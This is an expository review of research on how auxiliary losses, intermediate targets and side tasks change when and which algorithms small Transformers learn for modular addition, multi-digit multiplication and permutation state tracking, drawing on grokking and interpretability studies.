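Modular addition is a good task for testing these predictions, because researchers know roughly what a successful network computes and can watch that computation form. Given a and b, the network must output their sum modulo a prime p. With p = 97, there are 9,409 possible pairs. Suppose a researcher trains a small Transformer on 30% of them. It fits the training pairs within a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), but for thousands more it does no better than guessing on the other pairs. Then its accuracy on those pairs rises abruptly to almost 100%. This delay is called grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

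In an ordinary run, the network therefore uses two mechanisms, first memorising its training pairs and later computing the sum. An auxiliary loss could make this switch happen earlier or later, or lead the network to compute the sum in another way. Test accuracy can reveal a change in timing but not a different way of computing the sum, because the 9,409 pairs are all the possible inputs, and networks that answer them all correctly get the same score whatever method they use.

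### Adding with angles

On the circle where the network places its numbers, a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number. Increasing a by p adds k full turns and changes nothing, so the circle takes care of the remainder. To find the sum, the network needs the angle w(a + b), which follows from two identities:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

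It then scores every candidate answer c by

cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc = cos w(a + b − c)

The right answer scores 1 and all others score less. One circle is rarely enough, because wrong answers can score almost as high. With p = 97 and k = 1, the two neighbours of the right answer score 0.998. Networks therefore add up the scores from several circles with different values of k. A wrong answer that scores near 1 on one circle usually scores much lower on another. Nanda and colleagues found this procedure in 2023 by reverse-engineering a trained Transformer. It is often called the Fourier algorithm because it builds the answer from sine and cosine waves.

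Clock networks multiply the coordinates exactly as the identities require. Attention makes this possible, because it multiplies what it reads from one token by a weight that can depend on another. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, fixed the attention weights so that this route was closed, and their network learned the pizza algorithm instead, which starts from the midpoint of the two numbers' positions:

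½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies at half the required angle, or directly opposite if the first factor is negative. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t whatever the sign. They are also easy for a network to compute, since two ordinary units that output zero for negative inputs can produce one between them. The final score is

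|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c)

The first factor is a weakness because when a and b sit on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and every candidate scores close to zero. Networks compensate by using several circles. When the researchers kept only one circle in the pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%. A clock network with three circles still had perfect accuracy.

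The same factor distinguishes the two. On a scale where 1 means that the score of the correct answer does not depend on a − b, the pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the learned attention a network could use. Networks that could use little of it became pizza networks, and those that could use more became clock networks. The boundary was fairly sharp and moved as the networks got wider. Only about a third of their one-layer networks passed a strict test for circular representations. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not work out.

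All the networks in these comparisons were trained on the same pairs with the same loss, and all reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs. An auxiliary loss could therefore still change the algorithm, though how much it could change depends on the level at which the algorithm is described. *On the geometry and topology of representations* examined hundreds of trained circuits, treating all the neurons behind one representation as a single object, and concluded that both architectures use the same algorithm after all.

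### One contrastive loss, three groupings

The most direct test of an auxiliary loss on this task is Gunner Howe's *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, from July 2026. Howe trained one-layer Transformers with p = 97 on 30% of the pairs, for up to 50,000 epochs. The auxiliary loss was contrastive, which means that it is low when examples in the same group have similar internal representations and examples in different groups have dissimilar ones. If zᵢ is the representation of example i, after a linear map and scaling to length 1, the loss for that example is the average over its group members q of

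−log [exp(zᵢ·z_q / 0.1) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ / 0.1)]

where j runs over all other training examples.

Howe kept this formula fixed and changed only the groups. In one condition, pairs with the same a + b belonged together. This added no new information, because the main loss already used those labels. In another, pairs with the same a − b belonged together. That is the wrong answer to the task, but it needs the same ingredients:

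cos w(a − b) = cos wa cos wb + sin wa sin wb

This formula differs from the one for a + b only by a sign. A third condition used random groups of the same sizes as the real ones. A network can fit random groups only by memorising them. Howe counted a run as successful once its held-out accuracy stayed at 95% or more.

| Auxiliary groups | Successful runs | Median epochs | Fastest run |
|---|---|---|---|
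| None | 10 of 10 | 19,950 | 5,500 |
| Same a + b, λ = 0.1 | 8 of 10 | 28,725 | 5,100 |
| Same a + b, λ = 0.3 | 6 of 10 | 33,325 | 2,850 |
| Same a + b, λ = 1 | 8 of 10 | 24,400 | 2,000 |
| Same a − b, all λ | 14 of 15 | 25,200 | 12,950 |
| Random, all λ | 0 of 20 | over 50,000 | none |
| None, weight size copied from the a + b runs | 0 of 15 | over 50,000 | none |

All ten ordinary runs succeeded, so the a + b groups could not have made a failing task succeed. They did make some runs faster, and the best took 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 for the same seed without the auxiliary loss. But 8 of the 30 runs with the loss stalled. The loss probably caused the stalls, though this isn't certain, because eight stalls spread at random over all 40 runs would miss the ten ordinary ones about 8% of the time. At λ = 1, the median run needed 80% as many epochs as its ordinary counterpart, but each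 epoch took about 1.5 times as long, so the typical run took more time overall.

The stalled runs were still improving when training ended, and one had reached 28% on held-out pairs. The a + b results therefore seem to show a change in timing, with learning sometimes faster and sometimes slower. In the a − b groups, the success rate barely fell and the typical run was no faster.

With random groups at λ = 1, by contrast, held-out accuracy never rose above 2%, and fitting the training pairs took 10,000 to 15,000 epochs. These networks were still memorising at the end of the budget, long after ordinary networks with the same seeds had switched to computing the answers. This looks like the selection effect that the theory predicts, though here the added loss favoured memorisation. It could also be an extreme delay. One could test this by removing the random groups at epoch 50,000 and seeing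 whether the network then groks.

In a companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, Howe (2026) ran that kind of removal test for the a + b groups. When the loss was on for only the first 2,000 epochs, all ten runs succeeded, at a median of 2.7 times the ordinary speed. When it stayed on throughout, eight runs succeeded, at a median of 1.25 times. The loss evidently helps early in training, and the network doesn't need it afterwards.

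The companion paper also tested groups that a network can learn without memorising but can't easily express with sines and cosines. Two pairs shared a group if their first numbers fell in the same band of ten and so did their second numbers. Only 1 of 15 runs succeeded, which is statistically indistinguishable from the random groups, although several of the failed runs had substantial held-out accuracy by the end. Howe also tried grouping only (a, b) with (b, a), which gives the network little information but in the right form. Less than a third of the training pairs had a partner in the training set, yet this grouping was more reliable than the full set of labels. All 15 runs succeeded, again with a median speed-up of 2.7.

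### Most of the speed came from smaller weights

The contrastive loss also raised the network's weight norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) from about 50 to between 105 and 150. Earlier in 2026, Truong and colleagues had found that the time to grokking grows exponentially with this norm. Howe therefore rescaled the weights in ordinary runs to match the norm recorded at each epoch of an a + b run. None of the 15 matched runs succeeded. Their outputs became extremely confident on the training pairs, and learning nearly stopped. So the larger norm can't explain why the a + b groups sometimes helped, but it probably explains why training with them sometimes stalled.

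Howe then kept the a + b loss but clamped the norm at 45 by rescaling the weights to that size after every step. All ten runs now succeeded, at a median of 8.6 times the ordinary speed, and the fastest took 850 epochs. In the companion paper, ordinary training with the norm clamped at its best setting, near 45, was just as fast, so Howe's runs are not strong evidence that the auxiliary loss speeds up training.

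The loss still made training less sensitive to the clamped norm. Each increase of 10 in the norm slowed ordinary training about 31-fold, but slowed training with the a + b groups only 1.22-fold. Below a norm of about 40, ordinary training took only hundreds of epochs, and adding the contrastive loss made it slower. All five runs that combined the commuted pairs with the clamp succeeded, with a median speed-up of 17-fold, the best result for any combination in either paper.

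Like clamping, Grokfast contains no information about addition. This method, by Lee and colleagues, amplifies the part of the gradient that changes slowly from step to step. In Howe's experiments, it succeeded in all five runs and cut the median wait by about a quarter. Combining Grokfast at its standard strength with the a + b groups made all ten runs fail, although each method had worked alone. These results apply only to tasks where generalisation is delayed, and on small parity problems and toy grammars Howe's networks generalised from the start.

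### Nobody compared the finished circuits

Neither of Howe's papers shows whether the auxiliary loss changed the algorithm in the runs that succeeded. The first paper measured the share of the number representations that the eight strongest frequencies accounted for, how tightly held-out pairs clustered by answer, and how similar a network's representations were to its own final ones. It did not compare the final networks from ordinary and a + b runs, or ablate or patch any components.

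These measurements track the onset of grokking well. In all 95 runs, no network generalised before its representations had started to change, and none had more than 80% of its representation in eight frequencies without generalising. But clock and pizza networks both begin by placing numbers on circles, so both would show concentrated frequencies. The test based on a − b could have told them apart. The clustering measure has another weakness, because the a + b loss trains for that kind of clustering.

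In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) measured what share of the variation in a network's hidden activity depends only on a + b, and they point out that a high share doesn't by itself mean correct predictions. They also show that training loss can be a poor guide to the stage a network has reached. In 20 runs with p = 31 and an unusual optimiser that takes steps of fixed length, held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90% while the training loss varied by less than 8%. A researcher who matched two such networks on training loss could be comparing one that memorises the training examples with one that computes the answer.

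### Geometry and experts

Constraints on a network's internal geometry can shorten the wait much more than Howe's loss did. Howe reports that Tiwari and colleagues penalised the length of hidden activations, an auxiliary objective in the strict sense, and obtained grokking up to 6.3 times sooner. Projection is a harder version of the same idea that rescales every hidden vector to length 1. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) tested it in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* with p = 113, using all 16 combinations of four choices: projection, normalised output weights, sharper outputs and weight decay.

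With weight decay on, successful runs took 8 to 37 times as long on average without projection as with it. In one setting, projection cut the average from 24,680 epochs to 660. But projection wasn't necessary for success, since all ten runs succeeded without it in several settings. Nor was it sufficient, since projected networks never succeeded when they had neither weight decay nor normalised output weights. Projection also changes the size of the numbers that reach the output layer, so the benefit may come from scale rather than geometry.

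These experiments also show that a delay can easily be mistaken for a failure. With neither projection nor changes to the output layer, two of ten runs succeeded within 50,000 epochs, taking 44,100 on average. With projection added, all ten succeeded, taking 4,500 on average. If the researchers had stopped at 30,000 epochs, they would have recorded no successes without projection and ten with it.

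Networks that grokked early also did not always stay accurate. Two-layer networks trained with the full set of constraints grokked in about 1,600 epochs instead of 18,000, but by epoch 50,000 only 20 of the 25 were still above 95% accuracy, compared with 23 of the 25 ordinary networks. Hampton and colleagues did find that the networks differed internally. Number representations ended up varying along about 23 effective dimensions in the ordinary networks and about 80 in the constrained ones. But the constrained networks had started from hand-chosen sines and cosines and used no weight decay, so this difference could have several causes, and the study did not identify the circuits the networks learned.

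Mixture-of-experts networks may be another case. They replace a Transformer's feedforward block, which processes each token separately after attention, with several smaller blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to one of them. An auxiliary loss stops the router from sending every token to the same expert. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained such networks on addition modulo 113. All 20 runs with four experts succeeded within 40,000 epochs, compared with 12 of 20 runs without experts, and they were about three times as fast as the successful runs without experts.

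To find out whether the load-balancing loss was responsible, they trained a network with that loss and a single expert, and saw no speed-up. This control is weaker than it looks. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives the loss in its common form, for n experts, as

n(f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With one expert, both quantities are always 1. The loss is then constant and its gradient is zero, so it could not have affected training at all. The control confirms that the speed-up needs several experts. It can't show whether the loss contributes once there are several, which would take a run with four experts and the loss switched off.

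In the same study, four of five runs still succeeded with the router frozen at its random starting weights, but they took about 25,000 to 40,000 epochs, compared with 5,000 to 10,000 when the router was trained. Training the router sped up grokking but had no detectable effect on how the work was divided between attention and the experts, as measured by accuracy after removing the experts.

### Sums that ordinary training does not learn

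With ordinary training, a network usually learns to add two numbers eventually, but adding many numbers modulo q is much harder. As with parity, which is the case q = 2, the training loss may not fall, in which case there isn't even a memorising phase. In *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding a second target. On a random share of the training examples, the network had to give the sum modulo Kq instead of modulo q, with K between 4 and 9.

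If q = 31, K = 4 and the numbers add up to 100, the main target is 7, because the sum has wrapped around 31 three times. The auxiliary target is 100, because the sum is below 4 × 31 = 124. Eight random numbers below 31 add up to 120 on average and never to more than 240, so the main target usually wraps three or four times and the auxiliary one at most once. This makes the auxiliary problem easier, and reducing its answer modulo 31 gives the main target.

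With 100,000 training examples of this size, the auxiliary modulus method reached 89.1% accuracy. An earlier method by Saxena and colleagues, which makes training easier by replacing many of the numbers with zeros, reached 3.2%, no better than guessing. With a million examples, the two methods were almost equally accurate, at 99.4% and 98.6%. For 16 numbers modulo 97, however, the earlier method was still no better than guessing with a million examples, while the auxiliary modulus method reached 81.9%.

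These differences in success were measured only over short training runs. Every run lasted ten epochs, or 4,000 weight updates for the smaller dataset and 40,000 for the larger one. Nobody trained the failing networks ten or a hundred times longer to see whether they would catch up. For the largest problems, the researchers also gave the network each input as angles on two circles, one for each modulus. The network still receives the extra circle at test time, so part of the gain on those problems may come from the richer input and not from the auxiliary loss.

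Kikuchi and colleagues did not look inside the networks. Doing so would have been useful because the auxiliary target suggests a specific alternative to the Fourier algorithm. A network could keep something close to an ordinary running total and reduce it at the end, or it could add angles on a slower circle. Both methods would give the same accuracy.

### More neurons for the same algorithm

The clearest evidence of a changed circuit in this area comes from a study that left the loss alone. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. In ordinary training, some neurons receive much larger gradients than others. The researchers rescaled the gradients in the first hidden layer so that every neuron's had the same size, without changing its direction. They then measured how many neurons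 the network was effectively using:

(a₁ + a₂ + … + a₂₅₆)² / (a₁² + a₂² + … + a₂₅₆²)

where aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. If 100 neurons have equal weights and the rest have none, the result is 100. Ordinary training gave about 154 and equalised training about 254. Test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

The explanation is weight decay, which shrinks every neuron's weights at each step. A large gradient can offset this shrinkage, but the weights of a neuron with a small gradient shrink toward zero. In ordinary training, about 84 of the 256 neurons ended up nearly unused. Adjusting each neuron's weight decay instead of its gradient produced the same spread-out circuit.

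Unlike the studies of contrastive losses and geometric constraints, this one checked the algorithm, and it found that the two kinds of network share a method but differ in its exact settings. For each kind, the researchers fitted the Fourier formula to the network's outputs on the training pairs, and the fitted formula alone then classified every held-out pair correctly. The test based on a − b gave values between 0.976 and 0.990 for every successful learning rule, well outside the pizza range. However, the formula explained only 57% of the variation in the ordinary network's output scores and 42% in the equalised network's. The equalised network also relied on more frequencies. When the researchers kept only the six strongest, accuracy was 86% in the ordinary network and 69% in the equalised one.

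The size of the circuit mattered once the researchers changed the network or the task. They deleted neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the most damage. The ordinary network fell below 50% accuracy after 23 deletions and the equalised one after 61. When they switched the task to subtraction, the ordinary networks learned faster, reaching 90% accuracy in 640 epochs. The equalised networks took 1,540, slightly longer than the 1,410 that a new network needed. About two thirds of the ordinary networks' advantage came from their nearly unused neurons, which were available for learning the new task.

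An auxiliary loss could plausibly have a similar effect, because it adds its own gradient to the neurons it shares with the main task and so changes how well each one withstands weight decay. Sager and colleagues did not test an auxiliary loss, but they did test dropout, which changes the objective by randomly switching neurons off during training. Switching off 10% of neurons at a time spread the circuit almost as widely as equalising the gradients did. In Smithline and Mascioli's Transformers, 30% dropout brought grokking forward to about 2,100 epochs, sooner than the mixture of experts did. The two studies used different networks, but together they suggest that one change to the objective can both shorten the wait and alter the circuit. Howe's contrastive loss may have done the same in the runs that succeeded, and counting the neurons in use would be a simple way to check.

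## Can intermediate targets teach multiplication that ordinary training never learns?

Multiplying two four-digit numbers without writing out the steps seems harder to learn than adding two numbers modulo a prime. In 2025, Bai and colleagues trained a small Transformer on the multiplication task in the ordinary way, and its accuracy stopped improving at about 1%. When they added a loss on one intermediate quantity, the same network reached 99%. The auxiliary objective seems to have made a solution reachable, not just helped the network learn it sooner.

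### Why the middle digits are hard

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that 47 has a₀ = 7 and a₁ = 4. In long multiplication, the product aᵢbⱼ belongs in column i + j, and each column also receives a carry from the column to its right. The running value of column k is

ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The last digit of ĉₖ is the answer's digit cₖ, and the rest is the carry into the next column. For 47 × 86:

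- ĉ₀ = 7 × 6 = 42, so write 2 and carry 4
- ĉ₁ = 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 + 4 = 84, so write 4 and carry 8
- ĉ₂ = 4 × 8 + 8 = 40, so write 0 and carry 4

The final carry supplies the leading digit, and the product is 4042. Replacing 47 with 46 changes the running values to 36, 75 and 39, and the product to 3956. The hundreds digit goes from 0 to 9, although the only product in that column, 4 × 8, is the same, because the change in the units digit affects it through two carries.

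With four-digit factors, column 3 adds four products, and its carry depends on six more. The networks in this study generated their answers from right to left, so they had already produced c₂ when they had to predict c₃. But c₂ doesn't include the carry, because it is only the last digit of ĉ₂ and the carry is formed by the remaining digits, which were not in the output. The outer digits are easier because the units digit depends on a single product and the leading digits of the two factors largely determine the leading digit of the answer.

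### One small network, three kinds of training

Bai and colleagues trained a network with two layers and four attention heads from scratch on 80,800 problems. With ordinary training, it got about 81% of individual digits right but only 1% of whole answers. If errors had been independent across the eight digits, about 19% of answers would have been entirely correct (0.81⁸), so the errors must have been concentrated in a few digits that were nearly always hard. The network had learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ but had not mastered the digits in between. Its scores levelled off after 13 epochs and were the same after 60. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

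The second kind of training was implicit chain of thought. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) defines this as training in which a model is given the intermediate steps but does not write them when tested. That paper trained one network to imitate the internal states of another that wrote out its steps. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) used a simpler method, gradually removing the written steps, as Tsilivis and colleagues later did with running totals. With this method, a pretrained GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy.

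Bai and colleagues applied the same procedure to their two-layer network, deleting eight symbols of the intermediate steps per epoch, and the network reached 100% accuracy on held-out problems. The steps took up about 46 symbols, so they were gone after roughly six of the 13 epochs. The network then trained on answers alone, as the failing network had, and kept its solution. Ordinary training therefore preserves a correct solution but doesn't find one from random starting weights.

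The third kind of training used the running values directly. The researchers attached a small linear output to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict ĉₖ at the position where the network produces cₖ. If zₖʰ is the prediction from head h, the auxiliary loss is

L_aux = ½ Σₕ ⅛ Σₖ (zₖʰ − ĉₖ)²

with k running from 0 to 7. The network trained with this extra loss reached 99%.

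The loss specifies a quantity and roughly where in the network it must appear, because the added output is attached to the second layer's attention heads. Each head outputs a weighted average of information from other positions, and the added output can only take a linear combination of that average's components. The second layer therefore can't multiply the digits after its heads have gathered them. To predict ĉₖ well, the network must do most of the multiplication in its first layer and leave the second-layer heads to add up the results.

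The network with the auxiliary loss learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first, then c₂, c₃, c₄ and c₆, and finally c₅. This differs from the right-to-left order a person would use, but it is weak evidence about the network's algorithm. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) found that Transformers that multiply a long number by a single digit also learn the answer's digits from both ends inwards, whether they write the answer forwards or backwards. The paper attributes this to the training data, in which some digits are easier to predict from the input than others.

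Zhao and colleagues also trained a network to add four numbers. When they left the thousands digit in the training answers but removed its loss, the network never learned the other three digits, which stayed at about 90% error, the rate for guessing. The digits of an answer can therefore act as intermediate targets for one another. But in four-digit multiplication, the easy outer digits evidently weren't enough for Bai and colleagues' network to learn the middle ones.

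### Storing products on the way to the answer

Most of what Bai and colleagues learned about the mechanism comes from the network trained with implicit chain of thought. Its first-layer heads attend to pairs of digits, one from each factor, and store information about each pair at positions earlier in the sequence. When the network computes an answer digit, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. For c₂, these are the pairs for a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, together with the ones that determine the carry. The connections form a tree with the answer digit at the root and the input digits as leaves. A head produces only one weighted average per position, so two layers would struggle to collect ten separate products at the position for c₃. The network gets around this limit by spreading the pairs over earlier positions.

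A first-layer head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted sum of their two vectors. Plotting these sums for every possible pair produces a Minkowski sum, in which a small copy of the shape formed by one factor's digits appears at each point of the shape formed by the other's. Each weighted sum identifies the two digits, and later parts of the network can use it to compute their product.

The representations of the digits have a Fourier geometry, as in modular addition. One wave repeats every five digits, placing 0 and 5 at the same angle, 1 and 6 at the next, and so on. Another separates even digits from odd ones. Together they put the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism. A constant and waves of three frequencies explained a median of 84% of the variation across digits in the input representations and 99% in the final hidden layer.

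The first score, 0.84, is weaker evidence of a wave pattern than it looks, because ten digits spaced evenly along a straight line would get the same score. The score of 0.99 is much harder to get without a real wave pattern. The researchers also report a perfect fit after adding the two remaining frequencies, but with those included, the waves can fit any ten numbers perfectly.

### Do the two successful networks share a mechanism?

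Bai and colleagues concluded that the mechanisms are similar but perhaps not the same. The network trained on running values also forms a tree, with first-layer heads attending to the right pairs of digits. But for each answer digit, it also has one second-layer head that attends at once to all the digits that the answer depends on.

One network was trained with written steps that followed the rows of long multiplication, giving the first factor times each digit of the second and a total after each row. The other was trained with running values that follow the columns. Both learned a similar tree, which suggests that the tree is a natural way for a two-layer network to do this task and not just a result of one training method.

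However, the comparison relies on attention maps, which show where a head reads from but not what it passes on or whether the answer depends on it. The extra head is in the layer that the auxiliary loss was attached to. It might compute the running value used for the answer, or it might mainly support the auxiliary output while the model computes the answer through the tree.

Activation patching could separate these possibilities. In a two-digit version of the task, one could copy the extra head's activations at the hundreds position from a run on 46 × 86 into a run on 47 × 86. If the answer depends on a running value carried by that head, the hundreds digit should change from 0 to 9. If it stays at 0, the head is probably not needed there. Patching corresponding parts of both networks would show whether they use the same quantities, which matters more than whether their attention maps look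 alike.

Other arithmetic networks show why this is worth checking. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained a Transformer to find a given digit of a number written in another base. For example, 47 in base 5 is 142, so the digit in the fives place is 4. The network's activations contained the intermediate values of the textbook formula, but when they traced how information about the requested position reached the output, the route they found did not transmit those values. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could read the carry in language models. One attempt to swap the carry, tested on 64 pairs of problems, never produced the full answer that the other carry implied. The models may not use the carry in that form, or the intervention may have been in the wrong place.

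Testing on longer numbers could also help show whether a network has learned a general procedure for carrying, which might handle five-digit factors, or a tree tied to particular positions, which would not. Failure would be ambiguous, because a network can have learned the procedure and still have no usable representation of positions it has never seen. But systematic differences in how the two networks fail would be good evidence that their mechanisms differ. Implicit chain of thought may be particularly weak on this test, since in the running-total experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues, accuracy on unfamiliar inputs fell as training removed more of the written steps.

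*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) illustrates what a general procedure can achieve. Wei argues that multiplication only seems to need distant inputs because the digits are laid out in a line and the network must answer in a fixed number of passes. On a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 adjustable weights learned this step from binary numbers of up to six bits, then multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without error in the test.

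This doesn't refute Bai and colleagues' claim, which concerns Transformers that read a line of digits. Wei's network starts from a grid with all the digit products already computed and applies its step thousands of times to reach an answer. Its training targets were also intermediate states, so it had even more step-by-step supervision than the other networks. Transformers that Wei trained on the same intermediate targets learned the single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them on larger grids.

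### Ordinary training with better data

The claim that ordinary training never learns four-digit multiplication is true of one recipe, which trains for sixty epochs on 80,800 problems, all with four-digit factors. That is about 4.8 million examples, counting repeats. Deng and colleagues had already done better without intermediate targets, reaching 29% accuracy on four-digit multiplication by training GPT-2 Small directly on answers. They used ten times as many problems and a network that had already been trained on text. The same approach reached 1% on five-digit multiplication.

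The mix of training problems seems to matter more than the network's size. In Qiu, Li and colleagues' *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024), a deeper network that wrote five-digit products from right to left got 8.7% correct. Accuracy rose to 99.9% when the researchers added many easy problems, in which only one digit of the second factor varied and the rest were zero. Depth still mattered, since with the easy problems included, two layers reached 33.6% and four reached 97.4%. The lack of easy problems may explain why Bai and colleagues' 12-layer network failed even though it was deep and used the right-to-left format.

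*Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) trained a network the size of GPT-2 Small from random weights on 300,000 problems of mixed lengths, padding every number with zeros to the same length and reversing the digits of the answers. The network multiplied numbers of up to 12 digits almost perfectly. Over 300 epochs, it processed about 90 million examples, nearly 20 times as many as Bai and colleagues' network, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the format. But it shows that Transformers can learn long multiplication from answers alone.

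An auxiliary loss is therefore one of several ways to overcome the same obstacle. Easy problems may help in a similar way to running values, because a problem with a single nonzero digit in one factor has only one product per column, which nearly isolates the carry. Nobody has compared the mechanisms that networks learn under these methods. A network trained on mixed problems might build the same tree, or it might use its extra layers to pass carries one column at a time.

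The best evidence that such a network can use carries comes from *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026). The researchers trained six-layer Transformers on a million four-digit problems, including many with long chains of carries. Without spaces between the digits, the network got 1% of answers right in its only run. With a space before each digit, three runs reached 89%, 80% and 78%. The researchers suggest that each space gives the network a position used only to prepare the next digit, though the spaces also allow more computation in general.

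Satariyan and colleagues then ran a patching test, which is still needed for the two networks of Bai and colleagues. They paired problems whose products in a given column had the same or nearly the same total but whose incoming carries differed. They then copied the activations at the space before that column's digit from one problem into the other. For column 3, patching after the fifth layer produced the digit implied by the other problem's carry in 84% of cases. When they varied how much the carries differed, the digit shifted from the network's original answer by the predicted amount in 95 to 100% of cases. The transfer was only partial in columns 4 to 6. For column 4, the carry first appeared at the space before a neighbouring digit and later moved to the space before column 4's own digit.

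The network may be using ĉₖ, the column total plus the carry, rather than the carry alone. The paired problems have the same column total, so copying either quantity has the same effect. Satariyan and colleagues' network could therefore be computing the quantity that Bai and colleagues had to supply as a target. Testing pairs with different column totals would show whether it does. If so, spaces between the digits and a richer set of problems were enough for ordinary training to learn ĉₖ.

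## Can a side task decide which of two algorithms a network learns?

Comparing the algorithms that different networks learn is easier on a more orderly task than multiplication. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow a few objects through a long series of rearrangements, and found that ordinary training leads to one of two algorithms. They then added other training tasks to test whether these could determine which algorithm a model learned.

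The network reads up to 100 moves, each of which rearranges the objects, and outputs the current order after every move. Three objects have six possible orders, and five have 120. The five-object version is a useful model of state tracking in general because Barrington showed in 1986 that many other problems, such as evaluating a logical expression, can be rewritten as rearrangements of five objects. In most of the experiments, the researchers took Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on 900,000 sequences of moves.

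### Combining blocks, with or without parity

With 12 layers, a network can't apply 100 moves one layer at a time. The associative algorithm gets around this by combining neighbouring moves into blocks, which works because the grouping doesn't affect the result: (ab)(cd) is the same rearrangement as ((ab)c)d. If h(t, l) is what the network holds at position t after l rounds, then

h(t, l) = h(t − 2ˡ⁻¹, l − 1) · h(t, l − 1)

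With eight moves, the first round combines moves 7 and 8 at the last position, and moves 5 and 6 two positions earlier. The second round combines those pairs into a block of four, and the third joins that block to the one covering moves 1 to 4. By the same method, 100 moves need seven rounds.

The parity-associative algorithm first finds the parity of the final order, which is easier than finding the order itself. Any rearrangement can be built from swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which doesn't depend on the swaps chosen. Going from ABC to BAC takes an odd number of swaps, and going from ABC to BCA takes an even number. A network can find the parity of the final order by counting the odd moves and checking whether the count is odd, which takes only a few layers however long the sequence is. This narrows the six possible orders to three,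 and the network then combines blocks to find which of the three is right.

Parity doesn't depend on the order of the moves. Zhang and Li (2026) prove in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* that, for three or more moves, parity is the only information about the final order that a network can always recover only from how many times each move occurs.

With three objects, one can write down exactly what parity leaves out. Put the objects at the corners of a triangle. Every move then rotates the triangle by k steps (0, 1 or 2) and either flips it (e = 1) or doesn't (e = 0). Parity is the number of flips modulo 2, and the total rotation is

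k₁ + (−1)^(e₁) k₂ + (−1)^(e₁ + e₂) k₃ + … (mod 3)

Each flip reverses the direction of all later rotations, so a network needs to track the flips to find the rotation, but it can find the parity without the rotation. Once it has the parity at every position, it could in principle find the rotation with one more count, without combining any blocks. Li and colleagues found no network that did this, and none that applied the moves one by one.

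### Telling the two algorithms apart

Both algorithms can give the right answer throughout the training range, so the researchers had to examine the network's activations to tell which one it had learned. They took two sequences that differed only in the first move, ran the network on the altered one, and at a chosen layer replaced the activations at every position up to t with those from the original sequence. In the early layers, restoring the first position was enough to recover the original answer. In deeper layers they had to restore a longer stretch, roughly twice as long with each layer, because information about the first move had already spread to later positions in growing blocks.

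Networks of both types showed this doubling when the two sequences led to orders of the same parity, but only the associative networks showed it when the parities differed. In the other networks, the final position already held the parity after roughly layers 3 to 5, so restoring the earlier positions at later layers brought back the rest of the original answer but left the parity wrong. This is direct evidence that those networks compute parity separately and use it.

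Linear probes also distinguished the two kinds of network, recovering the parity from early layers in parity-based networks but only from the final layer, or not at all, in associative ones. The researchers also scored each attention head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave odd moves significantly more attention than even ones. With three objects, the highest score was 90.1% in a parity-based network and 3.3% in an associative one. With five objects, the highest scores were 83.6% and 5.9%.

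Li and colleagues note that these patterns are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a network follows it exactly. How networks compute the part that remains after parity is especially unclear. In networks trained on three objects, the six orders formed a triangular prism in the activations, with parity along one axis, but which orders were paired varied between runs. They suggest that the networks may compute this part with a brittle mechanism, perhaps partly memorised.

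The choice of algorithm affected performance on long sequences. For each network, the researchers found the sequence lengths at which accuracy on the full order and on parity fell below 98%. Both fell at the same length in associative networks, but accuracy on the full order fell first in parity-based networks. The associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer sequences and tended to learn faster.

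### Steering with parity and with topics

Without any extra task, GPT-2 networks split about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia networks usually learned the associative algorithm if they had been trained on text first and the parity-based one if they started from random weights. Model size had little effect. Sometimes two runs that differed only in the order of the training data learned different algorithms.

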